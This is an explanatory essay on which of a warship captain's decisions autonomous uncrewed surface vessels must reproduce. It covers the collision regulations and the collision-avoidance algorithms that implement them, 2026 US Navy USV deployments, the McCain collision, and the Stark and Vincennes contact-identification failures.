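# Replacing a naval captain's judgment with autonomous decision-making: what is lost and what must be reproduced

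## What a captain decides, and which vessels now sail without one

A warship's captain commands the ship and everyone aboard, and is legally responsible for what happens to it, even when someone else is on watch. Several navies now also operate uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), which are steered remotely, by their own software, or by both. Some are speedboats packed with explosives, while others are as long as a small patrol ship, and their builders expect them to cross oceans. With nobody aboard, the decisions a captain used to make may be made by a person at a distance, by software, or by whoever wrote the orders before departure, or they may not be made at all. Uncrewed aircraft raise the same problem for the decisions of the flight leader, the pilot who commands a group of aircraft in the air.

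### A day in command

Suppose a destroyer is escorting tankers through a narrow strait in wartime. At four in the morning the captain is asleep and a junior officer on the bridge has charge of the ship. That officer works from standing orders, which the captain wrote, and which list the events worth waking her for: a vessel that will pass closer than a set distance, say, or an engine fault. Tonight a fishing fleet lies across the route. The collision regulations and the chart settle most of what to do about it. They do not settle whether to slow down and hold up the tankers, cut through a gap in the fleet, or go round through shallower water. So the officer calls the captain, and she decides. (Standing orders usually include some version of "if in doubt, call me". It is not obvious what should replace that line on a vessel with no captain to call.)

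By mid-morning the radar shows an aircraft that has left the enemy coast and turned toward the convoy. It is now a contact, the naval word for anything a ship's sensors detect and the crew must identify. The watch team compares its height and speed with known airline routes, looks for a transponder signal and calls it by radio, but gets no answer. It could be an airliner with a distracted crew, a patrol aircraft or an attacker, and every minute spent checking leaves less time to react. If the aircraft keeps coming, the captain must also decide whether to use force, and can warn it again, turn the ship, or fire.

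In the afternoon a tanker loses an engine and slows to a crawl in water where the enemy may have laid mines. Leaving would expose the tanker, but staying with it would endanger the destroyer and some three hundred people. The captain has to judge how much danger one tanker is worth, because no sensor can measure that. In the evening she is under orders to wait at the mouth of the strait until another destroyer relieves her, but the relief is late, the tankers have changed route to avoid the mines, and she cannot reach the admiral by radio. She must decide whether to stay where she was ordered to wait or go with the ships her orders were meant to protect.

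These five kinds of decision (safe navigation, identifying contacts, accepting risk, using force, changing the plan) affect one another. A captain who avoids the fishing fleet by going through shallow water has less room to turn when the aircraft appears. One who has decided to stay with the crippled tanker has a reason to warn off unknown contacts earlier. A design that treats these decisions as separate tasks, each with its own software module, could leave out those connections even if every module worked.

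A flight leader faces most of the same choices with less time and no staff, while also flying an aircraft. For example, four jets may be approaching a target under thickening cloud, one with a faulty radar and all with fuel for perhaps eight more minutes before they must turn for home. The fuel limit can be calculated, but the leader must decide whether to press on, attack from a worse angle or turn back. A controller on the ground or aboard a ship may be able to advise, if jamming allows.

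### Orders, intent and rules

Command and control is the authority a commander holds over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and communications used to direct them. Commanders cannot foresee everything, so their orders usually include a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. In the strait, the intent might be to get the tankers to open water by Friday, keep escorts between them and the hostile coast, and leave the route usable for the next convoy. Knowing this gives a captain grounds for leaving her waiting position that a set of coordinates alone would not.

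Mission command is based on this idea. The senior states the purpose and limits, and the subordinate decides how to act. This depends on the senior being able to roughly predict how the subordinate will decide, which among people comes from shared training and having worked together.

Some of the limits come as rules of engagement, orders that state when and against whom a commander may use force. They commonly allow a ship to defend itself against an attack already under way and against hostile intent, meaning that a contact is judged to be about to attack. The commander must infer what the contact plans to do from its course, speed, radar emissions and radio silence, and that inference can permit force before an attack begins.

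### What makes a judgment subjective

"Subjective judgment" here means a decision that stated rules and available data do not settle. Whether to stay with the tanker is such a decision, because two competent captains with the same orders and the same sensor picture could choose differently without either breaking a rule. A captain can work out whether the destroyer will float over a given shoal from the chart, the tide table and the ship's draught, so that question does not require subjective judgment. The choice about the tanker is still not arbitrary, since other officers can and do judge it good or bad afterwards.

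Rules and data can leave a captain without a fact, such as who is flying an aircraft, or without a priority, such as how many sailors to risk for one tanker. A better sensor or ten more minutes would supply the missing fact, but only a person with the authority to set priorities can supply the missing priority. Much of the optimism about machine command concerns missing facts, where computers have obvious advantages in speed and attention. Missing priorities seem harder to me, because somebody has to state them beforehand or leave them to the software's designers.

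Better equipment only partly solves the problem of missing information at sea. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the sea curves away beneath them, so a radar first detects a target at a distance in kilometres of roughly 4.12 × (√h + √t), where h is the height of the antenna and t the height of the target, both in metres. A radar with its antenna at 20 metres first detects a missile skimming the waves at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 92 seconds. For a smaller vessel with its antenna at 10 metres, the detection distance is about 22 kilometres and the missile arrives in about 74 seconds.

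Opponents also deceive by towing decoys, broadcasting false positions and hiding among merchant ships. Captains often choose to know less by switching off their radar and keeping radio silence, because an enemy can pick up a radar's signal from further away than the radar can detect the enemy. Delays also make reports less precise. If a report of a ship making 25 knots takes half an hour to arrive, the ship could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 490 square nautical miles.

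### Three arrangements under one word

"Unmanned" describes an absence, and people use it for at least three arrangements. Under remote control, a person chooses each course, speed and action, and the vessel carries it out. Under supervised autonomy, software chooses and acts while a person watches and can overrule it, much as in command by negation, the US Navy practice in which a subordinate acts on his or her own authority unless the senior objects. Independent decision means that software chooses and acts with no person in a position to intervene. (Software "decides" only in the sense that it selects one action among several without a person selecting it.)

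These labels fit single functions better than whole vessels. A boat may steer itself around traffic while a gunner ashore aims its weapon through a camera. The label can also change within a minute, because a supervised vessel that loses its radio link makes its own decisions from then on, whether or not anyone planned for it.

### Fleets in late 2026

On 14 October 2026 the acting US Navy secretary, Hung Cao, announced that a USV had deployed for the first time with a carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts). The group is led by USS Theodore Roosevelt and is bound for the Middle East. Cao gave the sailing date as 8 October, but *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group* (Vincent, 2026) puts the carrier's departure from California in late September. The Navy would not tell Vincent which vessel it had sent. It is very probably Seahawk, because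 its builder, Leidos, confirmed on 8 September that Seahawk was operating with the group, according to *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (Naval Today, 2026).

Seahawk is a three-hulled vessel of 145 long tons, compared with about 9,000 for a destroyer. *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that it is the first USV too large to stow aboard a ship to accompany a deployed strike group. Leidos delivered it unarmed in 2021, to carry surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. The Navy has not disclosed what it carries now, and Cao's remark to his audience ("Imagine having more guns out there") does not make clear whether it has since been armed. Seahawk had already made a long voyage in 2024, when it was one of four USVs that spent five months in the Indo-Pacific, C4ISRNET (2026)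 reports.

Two new organisations with similar names are easy to confuse. On 24 September the Navy opened its Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia. Singsit (2026), in *US Navy forms RASWDC to expedite autonomous tech integration*, calls it a command, but it trains sailors and prepares systems for the fleet. Autonomous Warfare Command is much larger, a four-star command serving all the armed forces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). When the Navy's center opened, Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer, said in a message that "a prototype is not combat power". His list of what else is needed, quoted by Ceder (2026) in *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat*, includes "authorities, and command relationships"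 along with networks and maintenance.

The next vessels will come from the Navy's medium USV programme, which called for ships able to carry up to 25 metric tons of payload for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, in waves of about eight feet, according to The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026). Seven companies entered the sea trials. On 29 September the Navy ordered ten vessels from each of three of them, Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million per vessel. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the first deliveries are due before the end of fiscal 2027. Saronic's design, the Marauder, is 180 feet long and has a range of up to 5,400 nautical miles (MarineLink, *U.S. Navy Selects Saronic for Sea Testing of MUSV Marketplace Program*, 2026).

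Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) lists three capabilities measured in the trials: perceiving the surrounding sea, navigating by the collision regulations, and completing a long mission. The article presents the list as partial. Of a captain's daily work, these capabilities cover navigation and the sensing half of identification. The Navy has not announced any test of how these vessels assess risks or depart from a plan.

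Crewed ships still take nearly all the money. Matthew Shortal of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, told a commission in September that he had seen reports of a 96 to 4 split between crewed and uncrewed, but he did not define what the percentages measure. *Navy must 'start killing manned programs,' defense official says* (Seck, 2026) reports that he also called on the Navy to cancel crewed programmes.

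### USVs in combat

Ukraine has used sea drones in more ways than most countries. Varenikova and Kulish (2026) report in *Naujas Rusijos siaubas* that its boats now carry anti-aircraft missiles and bring smaller drones within reach of their targets. TechRadar's *Ukraine's naval drones are moving beyond ships* describes one such operation, in which a Magura boat launched small FPV ("first-person view") attack drones at Russian radar equipment in Crimea. A pilot normally flies an FPV drone by remote control, watching the picture from its camera.

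*First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine* (Cawley, 2026) presents a fight in September as the first of its kind. The headline also credits the victory to a remote weapon turret, which normally has a human gunner watching a screen, so "autonomous" may describe the steering at most.

American forces first used sea drones in combat on 12 July 2026, in the war with Iran that had begun in late February. Three Corsairs, 24-foot boats made by Saronic, struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas naval base. *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes video of the boats approaching "independently", but the US Central Command statement it quotes leaves out who or what steered them. A maintenance facility does not move, so commanders could have chosen the target before launch and left the boats only to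 get there. They would then have delegated much less than if the boats had to find and select a target at sea. A Corsair also picked up the two crew of a helicopter that had come down near the Strait of Hormuz, and underwater drones cleared mines there.

Iran also has uncrewed vessels. Newsweek's *Iran's Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026) reports that on 29 November US forces destroyed one that they suspected of laying mines. Someone had to judge the boat's purpose without a crew to hail. In September, Iran had captured an American underwater drone. A submarine's crew might have fought, fled or destroyed the equipment, but the drone could do only what its designers had provided for before it sailed.

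### Who decides what, for now

Seahawk is the clearest public example of how software and people divide the work, although the account comes from its maker, Leidos. According to Leidos in Naval Today, the software steers in compliance with the collision regulations, avoids hazards, and goes around areas marked as keep-out zones. If the main communications link fails, the vessel can stay under control through another. It has also followed waypoints without GPS. People still choose the mission, supply the waypoints and mark the zones. Software therefore does much of the navigation, while people make most of the decisions about risk beforehand, when they mark the zones on a chart.

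None of these accounts describes a USV selecting its own target and opening fire without a person, or abandoning its assigned task because the task no longer served its purpose. Some cases may be secret, but in the published record, USVs can operate on their own in transit and otherwise follow human instructions.

That arrangement works while the people are there. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the case in which the controlling ship sinks while its drones are still at sea. For the drones to be of any use after that, software has to take over some of what the captain in the strait did during her day. The first question is what is lost when she is no longer aboard, which may include things that neither she nor her admiral ever wrote down. The second is what a machine must reproduce, which may not be everything, since a vessel with no crew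 has no crew to protect. The third is how a commander who sends the vessel beyond radio range could know, before it leaves, that it will decide as intended.

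## Keeping the ship safe: navigation and seamanship

Software has taken over more of collision avoidance than of any other part of a captain's job, partly because governments had already written down much of the work in the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, known as the COLREGs. These rules apply to every vessel on the high seas, with or without a crew. When two ships meet, the rules usually determine which one must keep out of the other's way. But a few rules leave the decision to whoever is in charge of the ship, and on an uncrewed vessel programmers have to provide a substitute for that person's judgment.

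### The collision regulations

*Navigation Rules* (2026), from NOAA, the US agency that publishes nautical charts, distinguishes three ways that two ships under engine power can meet when they are in sight of each other. A ship overtaking another must keep clear of it. Two ships meeting head-on must both turn to starboard (right) so that they pass left side to left side. If their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear and should avoid passing in front. The ship that must keep clear is called the give-way vessel. The other, called the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed, which lets the give-way vessel predict where it will be.

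A ship under power must also keep clear of sailing vessels, vessels that cannot manoeuvre freely, and boats fishing with nets or other gear that restricts their movement. This rule required the destroyer in the strait to keep clear of most of that fishing fleet, but not of a boat trailing a few lines, so a person or a camera has to tell the two apart. When ships cannot see each other in fog, neither has the duty to hold its course and speed. Each must use its radar to work out whether a risk of collision is developing and act in good time.

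The collision rules contain few numbers. Ships must go at a "safe speed" and pass at a "safe distance". An overtaking ship is one that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side), but a head-on meeting requires only "nearly reciprocal" courses, so programmers have had to choose an angle themselves. According to *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), some studies use 5 degrees either side and others 15. A ship using 15 degrees could expect an approaching ship to turn while the other ship, using 5, held its course.

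Rule 2 is deliberately vaguer still. Its first half holds the owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting any precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", so they can be at fault even if the ship obeys every other rule. No list of these precautions exists. The standard is whatever competent sailors would have done, such as slowing down near a boat that is moving erratically. The second half allows a ship to break the rules when special circumstances make "a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger".

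Rule 17 governs what a stand-on vessel does when the other vessel fails to give way. At first, the stand-on vessel must hold its course. Once the give-way vessel is clearly not taking proper action, the stand-on vessel may manoeuvre to avoid a collision. When the two are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must act. It is hard to judge when each moment has arrived. If the stand-on vessel turns too early, it may move into the path of a give-way vessel that was about to give way, and if it waits too long, its own turn may not be enough to avoid a collision.

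### From radar echo to rudder order

A collision-avoidance system first detects other vessels, usually with radar, cameras and AIS (the Automatic Identification System, by which ships broadcast their position, course and speed). It then combines successive detections of each vessel into a track, an estimate of where the vessel is and how it is moving.

AIS and radar are the two main sources for tracking other ships. *NavEYE* (2026) notes that AIS position error stays fairly constant while radar error grows with distance, so a program that gives the two fixed weights will rely on radar too little at close range and too much at long range. If one source drops out and the program switches to the other, the tracked ship can appear to jump and change speed.

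Rain and fog make radar less reliable. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) models this in simulation. An echo's signal-to-noise ratio falls with the fourth power of distance, and the error in measured range is inversely proportional to the square root of that ratio. At twice the distance, the ratio is a sixteenth as large and the error four times as large, before any loss to rain. The COLREGs warn against making assumptions from "scanty radar information", but a program needs a numerical threshold for "scanty".

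Next, the system predicts how close the other vessel will come. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own. If neither ship turns or changes speed, the relative position after a time t is r + tv. The square of the distance is then |r|² + 2t(r · v) + t²|v|², which is smallest at the time to closest point of approach:

TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

The distance at that moment, the distance at closest point of approach, is:

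DCPA = |r + TCPA × v|

Suppose the other ship is 4 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north, and its relative velocity is 10 knots westward and 5 southward, so r is (4, 3) and v is (−10, −5). r · v is −55 and |v|² is 125, so the closest approach comes after 0.44 hours, or about 26 minutes. The other ship will then be 0.4 miles west and 0.8 miles north, about 0.9 miles away.

Patil and colleagues' simulated ship compares these two numbers with preset thresholds to decide whether to act. The threshold determines whether 0.9 miles is too close, and one that is sensible in a crowded strait might be reckless in open ocean with a poor radar. Under the traditional test, which is also in the COLREGs, a risk of collision exists if an approaching ship's compass bearing does not "appreciably change". In this example the bearing moves from 53 to 50 degrees in the first six minutes, and watch officers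 could reasonably disagree about whether that change is appreciable. The prediction is also sensitive to tracking errors. If the relative southward speed is actually 7.5 knots, not 5, the ships will collide.

The system must then classify the encounter. If one's own ship in the example is heading north at 10 knots, the other ship is off its starboard bow and heading roughly west-north-west, so the two are crossing and one's own ship must give way. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025) turns this step into logical tests. Its program treats a ship as the give-way vessel in a crossing if a collision is possible within a set time, the other ship lies in a sector to the first ship's right, and the other ship is pointing toward the first ship's left.

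The last step is to choose a manoeuvre. The COLREGs call for a turn large enough for the other ship to notice, and discourage a series of small ones. In a crossing, Krasowski and colleagues' program turns the ship at least 45 degrees to starboard. If the other vessel bears more than 45 degrees to starboard, the program steers towards that vessel's present position, which it will have left by the time the ship arrives. In the worked example, this means a turn of 53 degrees. If the ship held that course at the same speed, the closest approach would grow from 0.9 to about 2.8 miles. The ship resumes its route once the other vessel is far enough behind.

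Shallow water complicates the choice. Patil and colleagues' program compares the charted depth with the ship's draught plus a safety margin, and marks each square of the chart as passable or blocked. This keeps a ship from running aground, but it cannot represent the choice the captain faced at four in the morning, when the shallower route was passable and would have left her less room later.

### Simulations and trials

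These systems do very well when everyone follows the rules. Krasowski and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated situations in which two ships on crossing routes both used the program. They tested a 175-metre container ship and a 305-metre tanker, and neither collided. About 98% of the ships reached their destinations. The tankers complied with all the formal rules in only 83% of cases, mostly because they turn slowly and the checking program allowed too little time for this. Allowing 15 more seconds raised compliance to 92%.

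The researchers then replaced one ship in each pair with one that followed a fixed path whatever happened. The container ship collided in 2.8% of the 2,000 cases and the tanker in 4.1%. An earlier controller that had learned by trial and error collided about as often as the container ship. All these cases were deliberately dangerous, so the percentages are not rates per voyage. Krasowski and colleagues had left out the rule for last-minute manoeuvres because no ship needs it if all the others obey the rules. The omitted rule is close to the final stage of Rule 17, which exists because some ships break the rules. Including it might have prevented some of the collisions, though a tanker of that size has few last-minute options.

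Another test put the program in charge of one ship in each of 49 close encounters taken from recorded traffic off the US coast. The program avoided a collision every time. Recorded traffic is more realistic than invented traffic, but 49 cases are few, and the recorded ships could not respond to the simulated one.

Tests on the water are rarer. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two boats, with no collisions or rule violations. The boats were small enough that a crossing was over in fifteen seconds. In the head-on encounters, each boat planned to make half of the avoiding turn and predicted that the other would do the same. That prediction was safe because both boats ran the same planner. An encounter with a fishing boat steered by an exhausted skipper would be a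 harder test.

Language models can also avoid collisions in simple cases. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes a simulated head-on meeting in which the other ship failed to turn. The model recognised the situation after 99 seconds, turned to starboard, and had finished avoiding the other ship by 460 seconds. This case was simple because there was only one other ship, the water was open, and the rule book gave the correct action.

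The COLREGs may not resolve an encounter between three or more ships. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that they cover only pairs of vessels. For example, a ship with one vessel crossing from the right and another from the left must turn for the first and hold its course for the second, but it cannot do both. The paper presents the first systematic extension of the rules for pairs to any number of vessels. It relies partly on Rule 2, which puts avoiding a collision above strict obedience to the encounter rules.

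Simpler systems deal with other ships in order of priority. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) stress-tests one of these systems by searching for courses that two other ships could take to cause a collision. The weakness of handling ships in order is that a turn that clears the most urgent one can put the vessel in front of the next. The COLREGs warn against this, and a watch officer facing a fishing fleet would probably consider the boats together.

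Some simulations with several vessels have produced good results. Krasowski and colleagues had six simulated ships manoeuvre around one another. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance* combined head-on and crossing traffic with shoals, and its simulated ship, making about 15 knots, came no closer than 597 metres to the others. However, these demonstrations used chosen scenes, so they give little indication of how often the methods would fail in other scenes. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) still lists interpreting the COLREGs and turning them into algorithms among the field's challenges.

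### The USS John S. McCain

The share of collisions attributed to human error is weak evidence that people navigate much worse than autonomous systems would. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, cite an estimate that human error accounts for 89 to 96% of collisions. But people have steered nearly every ship, so they were bound to have a part in most collisions, and the estimate leaves out the collisions that crews prevented. It can also be hard to separate a crew's error from the equipment that led them into it.

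Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The destroyer's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had come to distrust its touch-screen steering and navigation system, which had issued 63 alerts that month. At about 4:35, after another false alarm, he ordered the system into a backup mode that gave him more direct control. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident that followed for the news organisation ProPublica, explain that this also removed a safeguard. Sailors at both consoles normally had to confirm a transfer of steering, but in backup mode a sailor at one console could take over without the other's agreement.

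At 5:19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both course and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over speed control. During the change, somebody also transferred the steering by mistake. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. The change had also uncoupled the controls for the two propellers, so when the second sailor tried to slow the ship, he slowed only the left propeller and the ship swung left. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* adds that a third steering position, at the stern, then took control while set to 33 degrees of left rudder. At 5:24 the ships collided. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

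The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), blamed the Navy's management of the ship more than any single sailor. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) identifies the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures. The board's full findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, support both sides of the argument that followed. The board found that the steering never malfunctioned and that pressing one emergency button would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. It also found that the design of the touch screens made the crew's errors more likely.

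The Navy charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. A Navy spokesman told Miller and colleagues that there was "no single cause" and listed complacency and overconfidence among the human failings. Northrop Grumman, which built the system, defended it. Miller and colleagues put much more of the blame on the system, finding, for example, that only a small box of green text showed which console had the steering. *Machine Failing*, a study of military accidents involving software, traces the trouble to the way the Navy bought the system from 2008 onward, without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. After the accident, crews told the Navy that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

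The case against the software's design seems strong, even though a well-trained crew would have known about the emergency button and Sanchez had turned down advice to put extra people on watch. The Navy later planned physical throttles and simpler screens for its new destroyers and 32 existing ones, which suggests that it did not think complacency was the only problem.

An uncrewed vessel has no exhausted helmsman, but control still passes between stations, for instance when a person ashore takes over from the software. Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe human actions on autonomous ships cluster in handovers and emergencies, both of which the McCain's crew faced.

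The Alnic MC was being overtaken, so Rule 17 applied to it as the stand-on vessel. The NTSB concluded that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger before it was too late to manoeuvre. The destroyer was not transmitting on AIS and did not announce its trouble by radio. A program recalculating the closest approach from radar every second might have detected the destroyer's turn sooner, but a 30,000-ton tanker would still have needed time to move clear.

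### Machinery without a crew

All of this assumes that the engine and rudder work. On a crewed ship, people spend much of their time keeping them working, which is easy to overlook when listing the captain's decisions. For example, an engineer hears an odd noise from a pump and tells the captain, who decides whether to slow down for a repair.

In June 2022 the Mayflower Autonomous Ship, an IBM research vessel, completed a 3,500-mile Atlantic crossing with nobody aboard. *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* (Panter and Falcone, 2022) reports that the ship's sensors and navigation software worked flawlessly, but its electrical power developed a fault. An earlier attempt had ended when a metal coupling on the generator failed. Both times a team ashore spotted the fault before it became a catastrophe, which they could do only because the radio link was working.

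Panter, a former US surface warfare officer, and Falcone, then chief engineer of a US warship, argue that uncrewed ships will tend to fail earlier than crewed ones, partly because they have no crew to notice signs of wear and fix minor problems. An experienced engineer can tell from water or grit in the oil that something is wearing out, even when the amounts are within permitted limits. Sailors can also clean cooling-water intakes clogged by sea life and push back circuit cards that work loose in rough weather.

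Panter and Falcone also describe a feedback loop in which computers monitor the generators and cooling pumps that power and cool them. A partly blocked intake can make the computers overheat and shut down, leaving the whole vessel unmonitored. If the vessel reports the problem by radio, an enemy can use the signal to find it. A crew can sometimes repair the fault without breaking radio silence. Panter and Falcone conclude that, with the same equipment and faults, an uncrewed vessel's chances of survival fall more steeply with time at sea than a crewed ship's.

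An uncrewed ship need not carry the same equipment as a crewed one. A designer who knows nobody will be aboard can fit a second generator, or simpler machinery that needs less attention. In 2021 the US Office of Naval Research asked industry for a power system that would need no scheduled maintenance for over 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. But spare equipment helps most against failures the designer expected, and a good engineer also notices unexpected ones.

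Long voyages since then weaken the more pessimistic versions of the argument. Seahawk and three other American USVs were deployed to the Indo-Pacific for five months, from August 2023 to January 2024, and the Navy's recent trials of medium USVs included a long mission. The deployment is weaker evidence if technicians often went aboard to make repairs. A fair test would compare faults and repairs on crewed and uncrewed vessels with similar machinery, and would count every visit by a technician.

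## Deciding what an unidentified contact is

There is no equivalent of the collision regulations for identifying contacts, and an airliner, a friendly fighter and an attacker can produce many of the same signs. The crew interprets these signs in the ship's combat information centre, where a tactical action officer runs the watch on the captain's behalf.

One of the most useful signs comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends a query to an aircraft's transponder and reads the code that comes back. The reply can mislead, as can a contact's course or radio silence. A hostile pilot can switch off his radar and fly down a civil airway, while an innocent one may not answer radio calls because he is listening to another frequency. Warships have made fatal mistakes both by treating innocent contacts as hostile and by treating hostile ones as innocent.

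### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the frigate USS Stark was on radar watch in the Persian Gulf when an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit it with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had known for an hour that an Iraqi military aircraft was coming. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, had been told by 20:05, when the aircraft was about 200 nautical miles away. At 21:02 the watch team learned that it would pass within four miles, and the aircraft's radar locked on to the ship for several seconds. A radar operator asked permission to send a standard warning, but Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, the tactical action officer, told him to wait.

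At 21:05 the Mirage turned towards the Stark. Moncrief did not notice the turn until 21:07, the same minute the pilot fired his first missile from 22.5 miles away. The missile hit at 21:09.

The crew knew the aircraft was Iraqi but misjudged its intent. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships every day. In the previous nine months they had made some 330 similar flights and struck 40 ships, none of them an American warship. Los Angeles Times (1987) reports that the crew also thought the aircraft's radar was searching rather than aiming. The ship's equipment did little to correct these mistakes. The operator of the console that detects missile radars had switched off its audible alarm because it went off too easily, and neither he nor his colleague saw a missile warning on the screen. The console's library of missile signals may have been out of date.

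Three days earlier another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The ship's crew called the pilot by radio at 39 miles, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff (clouds of metal strips that decoy radar-guided missiles). The pilot never turned towards the ship. The crew could do all this without deciding whether the aircraft was hostile, because every step took little effort and was easy to reverse. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated the attack on the Stark, concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

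### USS Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on the USS Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf and stressed that captains did not have to wait to be fired on. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's ship combat system, which tracks contacts and can fire on them automatically if the crew sets it to, but that morning people decided to fire. Aegis recorded its data, so investigators could compare what the consoles had shown with what the crew remembered. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) sets out both.

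The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the aircraft took off from a joint military and civil airfield and headed towards the ship. The aircraft was 27 minutes behind any scheduled departure and three or four miles from the centre of its airway. It answered none of the ship's warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

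The crew inferred that the aircraft was an F-14 largely from one IFF reading. An operator saw a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced it. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew away from it, and so picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew kept the F-14 label, though one officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

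The reports Rogers heard in the last minute contradicted the Aegis data. The recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily and sending only the kind of code that airliners use. When the ship fired its first missile, the aircraft was at 12,950 feet and flying at 385 knots. Crew members reported that it was descending and speeding up, and several later remembered 7,800 feet and about 445 knots. The petty officer who reported the descent most insistently, and who was shouting by the end, was sitting at a console that showed a climb. The officer who passed his reports to Rogers had the same figures in front of him but did not look at them, because he trusted the people making the reports. The large screens Rogers was using could not show altitude.

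Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way reject whatever does not fit. Another possibility is that someone read the wrong aircraft's figures. Aegis had first labelled the airliner track 4474, then changed the number to 4131. Two minutes before the missile launch, 4474 belonged to another aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen that aircraft's figures. Nobody has established that this happened, but it would explain the remembered speed. *Machine Failing* counts the Vincennes among the accidents in which the way the military developed its software made the crew likely to fail.

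The frigate USS Sides was watching the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, nobody had detected a fighter's radar, and earlier flights had been harmless. Some of his crew had identified it as an Iranian pilgrimage flight. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading toward his ship.

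The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He added that an attacker might send a civil code and might well choose to fly in an airway. Each point is fair, but together they mean that almost nothing the airliner did, short of answering the radio or turning away, could have counted in its favour. The warnings and the gun battle had very nearly determined how it would be identified before it took off.

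### How experienced officers decide

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Much of the earlier research had treated good decision-making as listing the options, scoring them and choosing the best. A captain with under four minutes can do little of that, and the psychologist Gary Klein had found that experienced people in other urgent jobs did not try to. He developed the recognition-primed decision model from interviews with fire commanders and presented it to a wider audience in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993).

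In this model, an expert recognises a situation as a familiar type and so knows which cues to watch, which goals are realistic, what should happen next, and an action that usually works. If there is time, the expert imagines carrying out that action. If it goes wrong, the expert adjusts it or moves on to the next action that comes to mind, and takes the first one that seems workable. When events do not match expectations, the expert should look at the situation again. The aircraft the Vincennes was tracking was climbing past 12,000 feet, which an aircraft beginning an attack run would not normally do, but that information did not reach the captain.

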